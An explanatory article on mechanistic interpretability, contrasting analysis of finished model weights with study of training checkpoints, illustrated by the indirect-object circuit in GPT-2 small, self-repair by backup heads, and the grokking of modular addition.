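# Interpreting finished neural networks without their training history

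## What it means to interpret a finished model

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. It now focuses mainly on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules the model ends up following, so researchers have to recover them from the model itself. Most researchers study the finished model, whose internal numbers no longer change, and try to work out what it computes. A smaller group studies how training produced those numbers, and some of its members question how far to trust conclusions drawn from the finished model alone.

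### The parts of a model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and they start out random. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in passages from a vast body of text, the training data. After each round, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter phase of training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Along the way they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The whole sequence of checkpoints is the training history.

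Once training is over, the weights stay the same for every input, but the activations change. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network calculates between an input and its output, and anyone who has the weights can recompute them for any input.

Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add their results to it, layer after layer. Attention heads move information between positions, so that a head working on the word "she" can fetch something from a name earlier in the sentence. Blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time, and often transform information or retrieve facts. Because every component adds to the stream, its state after layer $\ell$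 is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, write (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the numerical encoding of the input and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs in each layer. An investigator can therefore pick out one term and ask what it contributed.

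A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations $h$. If $\phi$ is the direction for "this text is in French", then $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the property is present, and adding $\phi$ to the activations should push the output towards French. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The definition of a feature isn't settled. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, wanted a definition that would include a car detector and exclude a "car and cat detector", while still allowing features that humans have no word for. His best attempt defined features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed, and he called that definition fuzzy.

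A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Its nodes may be attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the paths information takes between them.

Two experiments do most of the work of finding circuits. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and an investigator suspects that one attention head carries the name of the country forward. In an ablation, she removes the head's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether "Paris" becomes less likely. In activation patching, she runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", records what the head produced, and pastes that into the run about France. If the answer swings to "Rome", the head was carrying the country. The size of the effect is

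$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with the replacement})$$

where $M$ is some score, for example how far the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". Ablation shows that something about the head mattered. Patching can also show what it was. The same experiments work on whole circuits: a circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the investigator replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input. None of this requires anything beyond the final weights, so people who study finished models are doing experiments as well as observing.

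### Five levels of access

What an investigator can find out depends on what the developer shares. The table lists five levels of access and illustrates each with the same imaginary problem, a chat model that agrees with its users even when they are wrong.

| Level | What the investigator may use | A question it opens |
|---|---|---|
| A | The final weights | Which components produce the agreement, and does ablating them stop it? |
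| B | Also a reference model, such as the one before fine-tuning | Did fine-tuning introduce the habit, or did the earlier model already have it? |
| C | Also the training data | Which training examples contain or reward this kind of agreement? |
| D | Also checkpoints | When did the habit appear, and what appeared just before it? |
| E | Also the power to rerun or alter training | Does the habit still form if the developers leave those examples out? |

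Level B is easy to get for some open models because their developers publish the weights at the end of each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training, lists several such models in its appendix. OLMo-2-7B, for example, is available as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), after direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and as the final version. Someone who finds an odd feature in the final version can look for it in the other three to learn which stage introduced it.

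At level C an investigator can attempt data attribution, the search for the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. The simplest methods search the training text for word-for-word matches with the model's output. A match is good evidence that the model was trained on the passage, but much weaker evidence that the model would have behaved differently without it.

Level D adds time, in the form of checkpoints saved during training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) examines the finding that a language model's activations predict activity in one half of the human brain better than in the other. The study compared ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, and found that the asymmetry emerges together with the model's formal command of language. The finished model alone would have shown the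 asymmetry but not this connection. Checkpoints are also useful because the inside of a model can change while its behaviour does not, as *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) notes of earlier work on small models.

At level E, the investigator changes the training and observes the result. Barez and colleagues describe the basic design, the forked run, in which the investigator starts several continuations from one checkpoint, varies a single factor such as the order of the data, and compares the resulting models. They also describe a more expensive experiment, Deep Ignorance, in which researchers trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the same data. The models that never saw proxies for knowledge about biological weapons did not acquire that knowledge. This is direct evidence about where a capability comes from,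 which ablation in a single finished model could not provide.

The letters suggest a ladder, but an investigator can stand on a higher rung with a lower one missing. In particular, people often treat training data and checkpoints as one thing, and they are separate. A developer may publish every document the model read and none of the intermediate weights. An investigator then knows what went in, but cannot see when any structure formed. Or an auditor may receive fifty checkpoints from a company that keeps its text private, in which case she can date a structure to a narrow window of training without being able to read what the model was learning from at the time. Some methods need both. TracIn, which Barez and colleagues cover, estimates how much a training example $z$ influenced the prediction on a test example $z'$ by going through the checkpoints $c$ and adding up

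$$\sum_c \nabla L_c(z) \cdot \nabla L_c(z')$$

where $\nabla L_c$ is the direction in which the example would push the weights at that checkpoint. When the two pushes agree, learning from the first example helps with the second. Without the data there is no $z$ to test, and without the checkpoints there is nothing to sum over.

Loose vocabulary makes the confusion worse. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) describes "fully open" models as those with public training data, code and weights. A model with no public checkpoints would meet that description, although Olmo 3 itself comes with its checkpoints. Many researchers also use "checkpoint" for any downloadable set of weights, including the end product of each stage, so a paper that lists four "checkpoints" may be comparing four end products (level B), with nothing from the months in between.

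### Why most studies stop at the final weights

Part of the explanation is that training histories are scarce. The researcher Naomi Saphra said in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely include intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run is even rarer for large models. Outsiders do not reach level A with the most closely held commercial models. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that don't offer their models for download or disclose the data behind them. This is slightly too strong for OpenAI, which has released the weights of its gpt-oss models, though Barez and colleagues point out that the company has not fully disclosed how it trained them.

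The first models with a public training history were small. Pythia, a family of models from 2023, came with checkpoints from throughout training and became a standard choice for studying how models memorise text and gain abilities. It is now dated, and its largest model does about as well as guessing on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of knowledge. The OLMo models from Ai2 are newer and larger. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) required models with fairly dense public checkpoints and used Pythia, two generations of OLMo, and two models from a project called LLM360. The largest model it used had 13 billion parameters.

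More models with public training checkpoints became available in the second half of 2026. In September the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters, with data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanied a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every major stage of training. On 30 November, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) announced five small models with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints between them, mostly saved every 1,000 training steps. Anyone with modest hardware can now follow a reasonably modern language model through its training, but not the commercial systems that most people use.

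Scarcity cannot be the only reason, though, because researchers often ignore checkpoints that do exist. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), which compares the components of OLMo-7B across training snapshots, notes that the evolution of mechanisms had received little attention compared with fully trained models. Barez and colleagues open their chapter on learning with the sentence "Most interpretability research treats a trained model as static."

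### The dispute

*Interpretability Creationism* (Saphra, 2023), published in The Gradient, is the best-known argument against interpreting networks without their training history. Borrowing from evolutionary biology, Saphra wrote that anyone who ignores a network's development will find it hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis". She worries that finished networks are full of tidy-looking structure, some of it left over from earlier in training or a side effect of training, and that researchers will be tempted to invent a purpose for it.

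Saphra did not think ablation and patching were enough to answer that worry. An intervention usually tests one kind of behaviour and changes a few units at a time, so it can miss how features interact. It also puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, where it may fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Removing a neuron might ruin a model's French, she said in the Quanta interview, simply because that neuron has strong connections to everything else. She argued that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together during training, and researchers can check whether they do.

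She also had an example from her own work, in which her coauthors had trained the same kind of text classifier many times with different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training runs were getting stuck in separate regions of weight space. But the finished models were equally compatible with a more mundane explanation, that one cluster held slow runs which would have joined the better cluster given more time. Several checkpoints from each run supported the coauthors' suspicion, because models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some others did cross over.

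Saphra conceded that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that certain neurons respond to a certain property, or that some kind of information is recoverable from a model's activations. Later arguments on her side sometimes omit this concession. Watching training also does not replace experiment, because causal claims require interventions either way. She made the modest, practical proposal that researchers run any analysis of the final model on several checkpoints too.

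The best case for working from finished weights comes from Olah's 2022 essay, which compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from readable source code. The network's architecture corresponds to the processor that runs the program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its features to the program's variables. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field of mechanistic interpretability by the same comparison.

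Olah compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering software. Nobody could understand a language model by trying out all its possible inputs, since their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ordinary software has the same problem, but reverse engineers still manage to understand programs they did not write, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are a finite description too. Olah's argument can be extended to training history. If two training runs with entirely different histories ended at exactly the same weights, they would have produced the same model, and it would behave identically on every input. A training history might therefore add other information, but no further fact about what the model computes.

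That seems right, but it doesn't answer Saphra's objection, which is about what investigators can establish with the tests they have. Olah expected interpreting a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and thought it depended on breaking activations into pieces that people can understand one at a time. A reverse engineer has some assurance that such pieces exist, because a person wrote the program with variables in mind. There is no such assurance for a network because, as Olah put it in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, training goes straight from an objective to weights, with nothing like source code in between.

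How much the training history matters in practice therefore depends on how completely an analysis of the final weights explains a behaviour. If it explains nearly everything, it leaves little room for a competing explanation. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in its target behaviour, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that most circuit analyses cover a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so nobody knows whether a second training run would have produced the same circuit.

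## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so they called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They used only the final weights (level A). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes the circuit they found as the nearest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, and the most common benchmark for methods meant to locate a behaviour.

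Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

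### From "John" to "Mary"

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and giving the one left. The heads in GPT-2 small do something close to this.

The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Previous-token heads and induction heads provide the same information in two steps. At "went", previous-token heads record that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", induction heads (a common type that continues repeated sequences) use this record to attend to "went".

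At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) copy this record from the second "John" to where the name-mover heads will read it. Name movers attend to a name and copy it into the prediction. Normally they attend mostly to "Mary" and so copy that name. When Wang and colleagues patched out the S-inhibition heads' output, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

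Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges the model's predictions and helps it avoid large penalties when it is wrong. The remaining eight heads, the backup name movers, have little effect unless the main name movers are disabled.

| Class | Heads (layer.head) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
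| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" |

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (the position of the first "John"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which the names, the positions or both had changed, and pasted them into the original run. The resulting logit difference was close to

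$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ does the same for the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. So the heads send mainly a pointer to a place. With both signals reversed the logit difference fell to −3.16, and the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

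### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching cannot produce a map like this. Patching a duplicate-token head changes the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the head acted on the output directly or through a later head. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures one connection at a time, from a sender (an attention head) to a receiver (the input of a later head, or the final output).

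1. Run the model on the original sentence, and again on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". Save the output of every head from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the three-name version and hold all the other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
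4. Run the original sentence a last time with the receiver fixed at the recorded value, and let everything after it compute normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with the original one, and average the change over more than 200 sentence pairs.

The heads in between are frozen, so the sender's change cannot pass through them. If the logit difference falls a lot, the direct connection matters.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the model's final output. Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the output sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching those from 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Two more rounds of patching led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and then to the previous-token heads.

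Path patching shows that a head affects another component, but not what the head does, so the researchers checked that separately. For example, they calculated what each name mover head would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The evidence is weaker for some other heads. The researchers did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

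The map also depends on the replacement sentence. The three-name version removes the name repetition that the early heads detect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that under symmetric token replacement, which swaps tokens for similar ones, all four induction heads would fall outside the top 26 in a standard ranking of heads. With the three-name version, one of them, head 5.5, ranks second.

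### Three tests of a circuit

To test the whole circuit $C$ against the model $M$, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences. They wrote $F(C)$ for the average logit difference that remained.

The first test, faithfulness, is whether the circuit does the task as well as the model, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance. It used 26 of the 144 heads, or 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and token position. This result slightly overstates what the circuit can do, because the MLPs stayed switched on throughout. Removing every MLP after the first layer lowered the model's logit difference to −1.1, so the heads do not do the task alone. Wang and colleagues did not explain the MLPs' part.

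A more awkward weakness of faithfulness is that, used alone, it favors a simpler circuit over the one the paper proposes. This baseline circuit leaves out the backup and negative heads, but its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the proposed circuit's.

They illustrated the problem with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one works. Each circuit passes the faithfulness test without the other, yet an explanation that mentions only one is missing half of the mechanism. Completeness, the second test, deals with this by damaging the circuit and the model in the same way and checking that they still agree. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

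$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with those heads removed. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues could only sample. The circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes, where the simpler circuit did badly. Then they searched deliberately for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, and found some for which circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, most of the original 3.56. On this search the simpler circuit did about equally badly. The damaging sets mixed heads from several classes, for instance two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and nobody could read off what the circuit was missing.

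The third test, minimality, checks for passengers. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Without any S-inhibition heads, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01. Every head passed the test, but the threshold was low enough to include the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, which contribute 0.04 each, about 1 per cent of the model's performance.

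Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but a correct explanation should still predict such results.

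### The backup heads

An earlier experiment foreshadowed the failure on completeness. To check for duplicates they might have missed, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers (the heads that write the answer) at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

When the researchers repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over. They kept the eight with the largest effects that belonged to no other class, a cutoff they called arbitrary. In the undamaged model, four of these heads resemble weak name movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, and two focus mainly on "John". After the damage, both negative name movers did less harm than before, and one of them, 10.7, started to help.

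GPT-2 small has spare heads that take over when others are ablated, even though no heads are ablated in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that the spare heads may come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that it does not come to depend on any one of them. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment on the finished model can test it. Ablation can show that the spare heads exist and what they do, but those results fit several accounts of how they arose.

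McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, removed one layer's attention output at a time, and measured how the later layers changed. A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of what the ablation removed.

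DeepMind had trained this model without any dropout, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that they had disproved the dropout hypothesis. They did disprove the claim that self-repair requires dropout, but it is less clear that they ruled out dropout as its cause in GPT-2 small. They studied whole layers in a different model on a different task, and the same trait can have different causes in different networks. The direct test would be to train GPT-2 small twice, with and without dropout, and look for backup heads in each (level E), which neither team did. The evidence against the guess was one fact about how DeepMind had trained its model, which ablating the finished weights would not have revealed.

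McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training may itself occasionally break components, a kind of "natural dropout", and so favour networks that can cope with the loss. They also mentioned superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions, as another possible explanation. Both explanations are again about training.

Later researchers have learned much more about how the repair works, nearly all of it from finished models. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study by McDougall and colleagues of one of the negative name movers, attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. These heads suppress names that the model is already about to predict. Removing the name movers leaves them less to suppress, so part of the apparent repair is a drop in suppression. The backup heads instead attend more to the right name and copy it.

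Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the discovery of the backups into a general method. They measure how much the output changes when they remove a head $u$ from the intact model, and again when the main heads $S$ are already gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \text{effect}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Backup heads score high, while heads that are always important or never important score near zero. The score ranks one of the eight documented backups above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 67 per cent. Gong and colleagues proved that sometimes no measurement of single heads in the intact model can distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Adding the heads they found to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47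 to 0.24. An investigator still has to know the main heads before looking for their backups.

Whether "dormant" is the right word is in dispute. According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the most systematic earlier study, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) by Rushing and Nanda, had judged self-repair too noisy to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues think that it does have one. Instead of deleting a main component they turned its signal down by degrees, from full strength ($\lambda = 1$) through nothing (0) to the opposite signal (−1), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed. The contribution followed a straight line,

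$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

with a fixed slope $\gamma_r$. If a spare switched on only after a failure, the line would stay flat and then bend. A constant negative slope means that the component was responding to the main signal all along, and contributes more as that signal weakens. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. Most of their evidence comes from four larger models judging whether statements are true, where they could also partly anticipate the size of the slope from the weights. If they are right, much of self-repair is visible in a finished model before anyone damages it. Ahmad and colleagues still list as open the question of why models have this capacity at all.

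### Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand. Automated methods now search for circuits, and one family, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate all at once the effect of patching each connection. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the indirect-object task and scores methods by how faithful their circuits are at many sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the successful entries in a competition built on MIB combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable.

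Progress on such a benchmark is meaningful only if faithfulness is a good measure, and the 2022 baseline circuit had already shown that a high score can mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measured how often this happens. It compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same automated method, and checked whether the more faithful one also performed better on held-out tests. In one set of comparisons, faithfulness favoured the worse circuit in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites an earlier survey by Miller and colleagues in which seemingly trivial choices about how to do the ablation changed the score considerably. Even a perfect score would not single out one circuit, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour without error.

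Automatically found circuits also don't always carry over to slightly different sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on one version of the task and tested them on others. One circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. The score was already poor on the original sentences, so the search method explains at least part of the failure.

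The completeness test, which the 2022 circuit failed, would catch some of these failures. Researchers seldom run it because it is complicated and takes a lot of computation, and they have instead automated the test that the circuit passed.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that explaining what a circuit's components do still largely requires people. Researchers are also trying to hand this work to AI agents, but the indirect-object circuit is so well known that an agent that "rediscovers" it may simply have read about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from memory. The answer gets the main classes of attention heads right, but it credits the work to Anthropic (the team was from Redwood Research and Berkeley) and gives 5.8 as a standard induction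 head where Wang and colleagues had 5.5.

### The same circuit during training

Automated search did make one new kind of study practical. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges and colleagues, tracked the indirect-object circuit and three others over the training of the Pythia models (level D). Each model has 154 public checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. Tigges and colleagues searched each checkpoint of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

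Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of very different sizes, while each model was learning the task or just before. They therefore pass the timing check that Saphra asked for.

What happened afterwards is harder to guess from a finished model. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads also stopped performing their functions while new ones took over, and performance held steady. To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the circuit at the end of training and measured how much each of its three steps mattered at earlier checkpoints. The algorithm persisted even as the heads carrying it out changed. All three steps stayed important throughout, with scores generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for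 the heads that produce the answer.

Some of the reported turnover may come from the search method, which *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* later found to be among those that picked the worse circuit. The search method can't explain the result for head 4.6, though, because Tigges and colleagues scored the copying behaviour of individual heads directly.

This is mostly good news for people who study finished models. A description of the algorithm at the end of training would have been accurate for most of the run, and roughly accurate for larger models. A list of head numbers would not have been, and it may go out of date if a developer trains the model further. The circuits also differ in some ways between models. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. Heads that suppress repeated names lower the right answer's score in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help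 by suppressing the wrong answer. The Pythia models are also a single family, trained on the same data and tested on tasks easy enough for small models, so harder tasks that allow more than one solution might give different results.

Tigges and colleagues thought it plausible that self-repair lets a model change which heads it uses without losing the ability, and left the question to future work. Pythia's checkpoints would allow a first test of whether the heads that took over from head 4.6 were already acting as its backups before the model had trained on 30 billion tokens.

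## A network that learned modular addition

Researchers can explain far more of a network if they train a small one on a problem whose mathematics they already know. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around after a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 makes 1. The researchers trained the network themselves, so they had every level of access from A to E. They worked out its algorithm from the final weights, then used checkpoints from training to explain something odd about how it had learned.

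The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It received two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112, followed by an equals sign, and had to give the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each training step used the whole training set.

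The network soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen, as if it had memorised the answers. Then, after about 10,000 steps on the same data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

### The algorithm

The network places the numbers around a circle. It represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. Adding 113 to a number turns its angle through $k$ full circles, which leaves its sine and cosine unchanged. The angles therefore wrap around as modular addition requires, so the network only has to add them.

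It starts with the sine and cosine of each number separately. Two school identities combine them:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A third identity compares the result with each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This last quantity reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the right answer. Since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers for each $c$, the output weights can store them. The multiplications in the first two identities are harder because both factors depend on the input. According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and the MLP perform these multiplications together.

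Take a smaller case, 3 + 5 with a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1, so that $w$ is about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and −0.223 and −0.975 for 5. Then

$$\cos(w(3+5)) = (-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) \approx 0.62$$

and the sine comes to 0.78 in the same way. These are the cosine and sine for the number 1, the correct answer. The third identity gives the candidates from 0 to 6 scores of 0.62, 1.00, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90 and −0.22.

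With a modulus of 113, a single frequency leaves near-ties. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The network solves this by adding up five frequencies, so that the logit for $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. For 50 + 80, the right answer is 17. The table gives the scores of 17 and two tempting wrong answers, with all the weights set to 1.

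| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

All five waves peak together only at the right answer.

### Evidence from the finished network

Nanda and colleagues first looked at the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the matrix that encodes the input numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any real extent, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights that lead from the MLP to the logits reduced almost exactly to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

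Along those ten directions, the MLP's output closely followed $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$; these functions explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance. The sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

The ablations are the most convincing evidence, far stronger than the evidence for the indirect-object circuit. Erasing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's predictions clearly worse, while erasing everything except the five improved them and cut the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

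Four more networks with different random seeds used the same algorithm. Each used three or four frequencies, which differed between networks.

These ablations test which frequencies the network relies on, but they provide less evidence about how it multiplies. To study the multiplication, Nanda and colleagues had to rely more on fitting formulas to individual components. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons roughly followed a formula containing products of sines and cosines at one frequency. Later researchers have disputed this account of how the network multiplies.

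### What the checkpoints explained

The finished network generalises, but its weights do not show that it failed to generalise for thousands of training steps. To study that period, Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to build two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and are causally linked to it.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the general algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. It stays low as long as the network can fit those examples by memorization.

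| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, the network came to rely less on memory and more on the general algorithm, even for examples it had already memorised. The ordinary loss curves gave no sign of this change, because the leftover memorised material still spoiled the network's answers to unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal of that material to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The general algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it.

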